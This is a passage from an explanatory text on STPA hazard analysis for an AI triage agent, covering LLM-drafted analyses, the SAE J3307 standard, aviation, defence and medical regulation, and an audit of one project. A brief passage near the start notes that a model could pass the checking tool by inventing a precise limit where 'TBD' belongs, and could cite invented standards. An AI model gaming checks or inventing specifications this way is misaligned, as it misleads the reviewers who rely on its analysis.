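| Missed context | Staff describe how the system is really used before the model starts | Facts that seem too ordinary to mention |
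| Skipped types of UCA or missing links | Software creates every slot and rejects an entry without a link | Commands missing from the control structure, and links that are wrong |
| Different results between runs | The team records the model, settings and inputs, then repeats the run | Errors that every run shares |
| Invented standards | Software compares each citation with a list of real standards | A real standard that doesn't apply |
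| Reviewers who trust the draft | Reviewers write their own list first | Hazards that neither the reviewers nor the model considered |

The tool built by Tetteh and colleagues flags words such as "adequate" and requires each constraint to be measurable, so a model could pass by inventing a 200-millisecond limit where it should have written "TBD". Comparing models is also difficult. An early version of the tool matched entries by label and reported total disagreement when two models used different names for the same controller. Its replacement counts shared words but still misses many matches between entries with the same meaning.

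The number of UCAs is easy to get, but it is an unreliable measure of an analysis because errors can increase it. For a device with three sensors, one controller and two actuators, Chen and Fleming's method with four types of unsafe action gives 3 × 1 × 2 × 4 = 24 cases. If the model lists every sensor under two names, the number of cases doubles to 48 without adding a hazard. A model can also fill slots that should stay empty. Opus 4.8 marked none of its 156 slots as not applicable, even though stopping too soon, for example, doesn't apply to exporting a report.

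In the same analysis of the tool, Claude Sonnet 4 produced 224 UCAs but covered 16 of the 21 themes the researchers searched for, while Opus 4.8 produced 156 and covered 17. Longer lists also leave a reviewer less time for each slot. In eight hours, a reviewer could spend more than ten minutes on each of GPT-4o's 45 slots but less than three on each of Claude Sonnet 4's 183.

A better test would be to remove a few important UCAs from an analysis that experts have already checked, and see whether the model and its reviewer find them. The clinic could remove UCA-9, in which routine messages delay urgent ones, and run this test each time it changes the model that helps with its analysis.

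## What standards and regulators ask for, and what an audit found

A customer or regulator may have to decide if an analysis is good enough, whether a person or a language model drafted it. UN vehicle rules, US medical device law and the EU AI Act don't mention STPA. They require companies to manage risk, or to review a product again after certain changes, but let them choose the method. The documents that do name STPA are standards and guidance, which bind a company only if a contract or a regulator adopts them.

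### A standard for STPA

SAE International's *System Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) Standard for All Industries* (J3307), issued on 25 March 2025, is the first standard for the method. SAE writes engineering standards for cars and aircraft, among other things. The 42-page document defines the terms, the steps, the order of activities and the expected deliverables. A government can cite it in a contract that requires STPA, and a company can use it to show that it has done a proper analysis. SAE also lists uses outside traditional engineering, such as research on healthcare safety and the reliability of Google Maps, where the controlled process consists only of data.

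Mark Vernacchia, formerly of General Motors, chaired the task force that wrote the standard. *The First Cross-Industry STPA Standard* (Vernacchia, 2025) explains that the standard divides each of STPA's four steps into smaller ones. For each smaller step, it gives the objectives, the general activities and the required work products. The team must document these work products, so an auditor can ask to see the losses and hazards, the control structure, the UCAs, the loss scenarios, and the constraints with their links.

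The clinic's tables and labels contain most of this. But J3307 also covers matters the clinic example left out, including management support, who takes part, and the facilitator's role. It describes an STPA implementation plan, which sets out reviews, participation and quality control, with an example in an appendix. Another appendix deals with estimating risk.

J3307 specifies what a team must do, and a companion document, SAE International's *System Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) Recommended Practices for Evaluations of Safety-Critical Systems* (J3187, 2023), describes how to do it. Vernacchia (2025), in *Learnings from Creation of SAE J3307*, recalls that the task force began J3187 in 2018 thinking it was writing a standard, without knowing how SAE distinguished a standard from a recommended practice. The task force used SAE's existing FMEA standard as a template for J3307, which helped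 when one voter objected that J3307 should be only a recommended practice. In September 2025 the task force was still writing appendices to J3187 on security and medical devices, both of which the clinic could use.

The task force included people from the FAA and from companies such as Boeing, Ford and Google. About 95% of them were STPA practitioners, and the rest were familiar with it. They were qualified to define what a proper STPA contains, but their agreement doesn't show that teams who follow the standard find more hazards. The clinic could produce every deliverable and still miss Scenario 1 if nobody doing the analysis knew that the record summary refreshes at night.

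### Guidance in aviation and defence

ICAO's *Safety Risk Management Methodologies (SRM)* (2024) presents STPA as a complement to the safety management that aviation organisations already carry out under ICAO's rules. It recommends STPA for working groups that have time to plan, not for quick decisions during an emergency, and advises organisations to start with simple systems. It also explains that ICAO and STPA define hazards differently. ICAO defines a hazard as a condition or an object that could contribute to an accident, so it can count a worn tyre as a hazard, while STPA treats the tyre as a cause. An airline that copied its existing hazard list into step 1 of STPA would therefore begin with many of the causes that belong in step 4.

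The guidance states that nobody questions the validity and reliability of STPA's results, but researchers who tested them found both to be only weak to moderate. It also says in one passage that STPA models nonlinear and emergent behaviour better than other methods can, but lists a failure to address "dynamic, non-linear behaviours" among STPA's limitations. The second view seems closer to the truth for learned models, because a control structure shows who can command what but not how a model's behaviour will shift over time.

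In the United States, the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) recommends STPA for planning tests, though the guidebook is not a directive. Its example is the XQ-58A, the uncrewed jet flown by a neural network. After the mandatory safety reviews, the analysts found 50 more safety-critical issues, which led to 49 changes in the flight test procedures. The changes are better evidence than the number of issues, because a test team has little reason to rewrite its procedures for a danger it doesn't believe in. The guidebook also warns that the quality of an STPA may vary widely with the analysts' skill in the method and the participation of system experts.

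### Rules that leave the method open

Under the EU AI Act, the provider of a high-risk AI system must identify and estimate the foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and keep this work up to date throughout the system's life. STPA could help identify the risks, but the provider would need another method to estimate them. High-risk systems include those that sort emergency patients by urgency, so the clinic's agent might be one.

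The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101*, which took effect on 9 December 2024, sets rules for testing military AI in realistic conditions. Test plans must include a strategy for evaluating the safety of critical AI functions. Testers must also examine how the model interacts with the people and equipment around it, and the possible consequences of its errors. A program office could use STPA or another method for much of this work.

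As issued, however, the manual did not apply to reinforcement learning, generative AI or "other advanced types of AI". The department planned to add them once test procedures had matured. The manual's rules therefore didn't cover the kind of agent that flew the XQ-58A, or a language model like the clinic's, although it included an instruction for testers to plan for hallucinations. Leaving these systems out may be better than requiring tests that nobody yet knows how to do well, but it meant that their testers had to rely on general policy and advice instead of the department's most detailed rules.

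Some of that advice is in the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (February 2025). It discusses both kinds of AI but leaves the emerging problems of testing generative AI, and a fuller treatment of reinforcement learning, to later editions. It explains failures with the "Swiss cheese" model, in which every layer of defence has holes and an accident occurs when the holes line up. Its examples are two crashes involving self-driving cars, including one in which a car dragged a pedestrian. The analysis it cites found holes in oversight, design, maintenance and testing. The maintenance hole was that the cars' maps showed the wrong number of lanes, which an STPA analyst would call a false process model.

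### What counts as a change

UN Regulation 156, on vehicle software updates, has been in force since January 2021, and the EU has required it for all new vehicles since July 2024. A carmaker must have an approved system for managing updates. For each update, it must assess and record whether the update affects any approved vehicle system, adds or alters functions, or affects anything else the vehicle needs for safe operation. If the update affects the approval, the carmaker must go back to the authority. The regulation requires a judgement about safety but doesn't prescribe a method for reaching it.

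The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) generally requires a new submission when a change to a medical device could significantly affect its safety or effectiveness. Developers may retrain AI often, which could mean a long series of submissions. In December 2022 Congress gave the FDA the power to authorise predetermined change control plans. In such a plan, a company describes the changes it intends to make, explains how it will develop, test and release them, and assesses their benefits and risks. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the company can make those changes without a new submission. Any other significant change still needs one. The FDA issued final guidance on these plans for AI devices in December 2024 and updated it in August 2025.

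The EU AI Act defines a "substantial modification" as a change, made after a system is on the market or in use, that the provider did not plan for in its original assessment and that either affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. A high-risk system that is substantially modified needs a new conformity assessment, the procedure for showing that it meets the Act's requirements. If a system continues to learn, changes that the provider specified in advance don't count as substantial modifications. A user who substantially modifies a high-risk system takes on the provider's duties, so a clinic that altered its agent could become responsible for the assessment.

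The Act as adopted in 2024 applies these rules from 2 August 2026 to uses such as patient triage, and from 2 August 2027 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the first date to no later than 2 December 2027 and the second to no later than 2 August 2028. Providers should check the current text of the Act to see whether this amendment has changed the dates that apply to them.

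The Department of Defense's manual covers more kinds of change. Program managers must decide in advance what will trigger new tests after a system enters service. Their plans must cover new sensors and data, new threats, and changes in the design or the surroundings. Testers must also look for drift, a gradual, unintended change in the data or in a model's performance. The February guidebook adds that every retraining changes a model's performance, and that the size of the change generally can't be predicted. But it lets the people responsible decide which revised models need a new validation.

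| Rule | What counts as a change | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 156 | A software update | The carmaker assesses its effects, and seeks a new or extended approval if it affects the existing one |
| FDA rules | A change to the device that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, or a major change in its intended use | A new submission, unless an authorised plan covers the change |
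| EU AI Act | An unplanned change that affects compliance, or a new intended purpose | A new conformity assessment for a high-risk system |
| Department of Defense manual | Model updates, drift, new data or sensors, new threats, new surroundings | Tests according to criteria set in advance |

These definitions differ in how they treat the clinic's replacement model. The model adds no function, so a reviewer who looked only for new functions would miss it. If the agent were a medical device, its maker might use the FDA's approach to plan for such a replacement and specify the tests a new model must pass. The clinic's constraints could supply some of those tests, such as whether the agent asks about blood thinners. Under the EU Act, the treatment of the replacement would depend on whether the provider had planned for it and whether the new model still met the Act's requirements.

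If the clinic started treating children, the agent's intended purpose might change, which matters under both the FDA's rules and the EU Act. A nurse's growing trust in the agent is harder to classify under these rules because it changes neither the software nor the agent's intended purpose. The EU Act requires providers to monitor their systems in use, so they might notice the consequences of that trust. Leveson's leading indicators are meant to detect the growing trust itself, so they are worth keeping even where no rule requires them.

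Planning changes in advance saves work, but companies can miss the combined effects if each change looks harmless alone. The FDA therefore tells companies in its guidance to assess the planned changes together as well as separately. The reviewers of the 737 MAX had found that the FAA's rule for changed aircraft dealt poorly with combined effects.

A non-binding guide from VDA, the German car industry association, says that a company must review its security threat analysis after software updates, changes to the architecture, or new communication links.

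### The audit

*Quality Control for Real-World STPA* (Thomas and Young, 2026) describes an audit of one STPA project. A US government body had paid for several years of work to apply STPA to an important information system. The engineers were talented and experienced, but the project was not producing what its sponsor expected. An influential insider who knew STPA helped bring about the audit, which was meant to help decide whether to continue, change or pause the project.

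The auditors read the project's plans and STPA documents and interviewed the team, the program office and neighbouring teams. They then scored the work on 70 items based on J3307:

| Score | Meaning | Number of items |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Not addressed | 57 |
| 1 | Partially addressed | 10 |
| 2 | Mostly addressed | 1 |
| 3 | Fully addressed | 0 |
| – | Not applicable | 2 |

The project earned 12 of the 204 points available across the 68 applicable items, or about 6%. The team used STPA's vocabulary but had not carried out most of the required activities. Several of the activities it had completed lacked the evidence that J3307 calls for.

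Thomas and Young name three main causes. The project had no experienced facilitator to control its scope, pace and quality. Team members had no formal training in STPA. The project also had no implementation plan specifying who would take part and who would check the work.

They also point out that SAE did not publish J3307 until March 2025, so the team could not have followed it in earlier work. But the 2018 handbook already told analysts to list losses, draw a control structure and trace each constraint, so a team that skipped these steps wasn't following the method as its developers described it. A missing implementation plan is easier to excuse. The published totals don't show how many of the 57 zeros were for steps already in the handbook.

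The auditors have a stake in STPA. Thomas helped develop it, and William Young created STPA-Sec. They recommend training, facilitators, certified practitioners and formal sign-off by a lead STPA engineer, which would all create work for specialists like them. The Defense Department's guidebook on autonomous systems supports their view that expertise affects the results. But an auditor with no stake in STPA might also have asked whether a different method would have suited the project better.

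### When "it was done badly" is a fair defence

According to Thomas and Young, the standard helped explain a lack of progress that people might otherwise have blamed on STPA itself. This defence is reasonable within limits, because a team that leaves out most of a method has hardly tested it.

The audit doesn't show that the missing work caused the poor results. The auditors examined a project they already knew was in trouble. Successful analyses from before 2025 might also score badly on the same 70 items, since their teams had no standard to follow either. If the XQ-58A analysis earned only 20 points, a score of 12 would do little to explain the poor results. J3307 also covers facilitators and implementation plans, so the auditors may have marked the project down for lacking them and then named the same gaps as causes of the low score.

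Blaming failures on poor execution is unfalsifiable if supporters decide whether a team did STPA properly only after seeing the result, because they can then credit STPA with every success and blame the team for every failure. J3307 allows a better test because it sets most of the requirements in advance. Auditors could score 30 completed projects against it without knowing how they had turned out, while other people counted the serious problems each analysis had missed. If high-scoring projects missed as many problems as low-scoring ones, poor execution would no longer be a good explanation.

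Supporters could still explain away a failure in such a test. J3307 advises practitioners to keep up with improvements to STPA, such as Thomas's revised scenario step, so supporters could blame the failure on an older version. They could also decide afterwards that the facilitator lacked experience. A sponsor can prevent this by specifying the STPA version and the facilitator's qualifications in the contract before work begins.

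If supporters discount a badly done STPA as evidence about the method, they also have to discount badly done analyses that use other methods, such as FMEA. The older assessments in the FAA evaluation may have been badly done FMEAs.

Even when the defence is true, it counts against the method in one respect, because capable engineers spent years on a project they called STPA and did little of it. Medical researchers distinguish between how well a drug works when taken exactly as prescribed and how well it works among ordinary patients, some of whom forget or stop. A manager choosing a hazard analysis needs something like the second figure, the share of teams setting out to use STPA that get useful results. One audit can't provide that figure, especially one that Thomas and Young say came about partly by luck. Other projects may have struggled without anyone examining them.

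### Time, training and facilitators

Thomas and Young recommend two to five days of training, followed by a first project with a facilitator. They say the Air Force took about one to two weeks to follow these steps before its AI-flown aircraft took off, which fits the 11 days of sessions that Bowers and Thomas describe. That timing is a poor guide to how long other projects will take, because the aircraft's design was fixed, the analysts had a particular flight to prepare for, and the test team already knew the system well.

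Suppose the clinic sends five people on a three-day course and then has them work full-time on the analysis for two weeks. That takes 15 + 50 = 65 person-days, not counting the facilitator's time. Much of this work is needed only once, but the clinic would have to train new staff as people left and bring back some of the same people after each important update.

Training people in STPA doesn't guarantee that they will use it. Google taught its first class of 40 people in 2021. Employees told the trainers that examples such as the Mars Polar Lander were interesting but didn't seem to apply to pure software, so the trainers added examples from Google's own systems. In an early workshop, seven participants brought seven unrelated systems, and the instructors struggled to learn enough about each to give useful advice. A later three-day workshop filled up within days, but only about half of those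 who registered came, and most of those never tried STPA on their own system. Fewer than about a quarter of those who registered therefore used what they had learned.

Google's trainers responded with 30- and 60-minute tutorials to find out who was interested enough to take the full workshop. They then began recording lessons with homework, so that each person would have started an analysis by the end of the course, when an expert could join. This should use the expert's time better than involving them from the start, but it also means that beginners draw the first control structure, which Google found the hardest part to teach.

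Official sources disagree about how much effort STPA takes. VDA rates the effort as medium to high and says that the documentation takes much longer than with older methods. It rates a structured "what if" discussion, which needs no special tools, as low to medium effort, but warns that this goes into less depth. ICAO considers STPA likely to produce richer results with comparatively fewer resources. Neither gives hours or prices to support its view. Both could be partly right, since the students in Stuttgart took longer with STPA but also wrote down more requirements.

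The STPA handbook and some STPA tools are free, but people's time is scarce, particularly in small organisations where everyone already has a full workload and contractors do much of the work. ICAO suggests that such organisations carry out an analysis together. Several clinics using the same agent could share a facilitator and most of a control structure, but each would still have to add its own details, such as how often its record summary refreshes.
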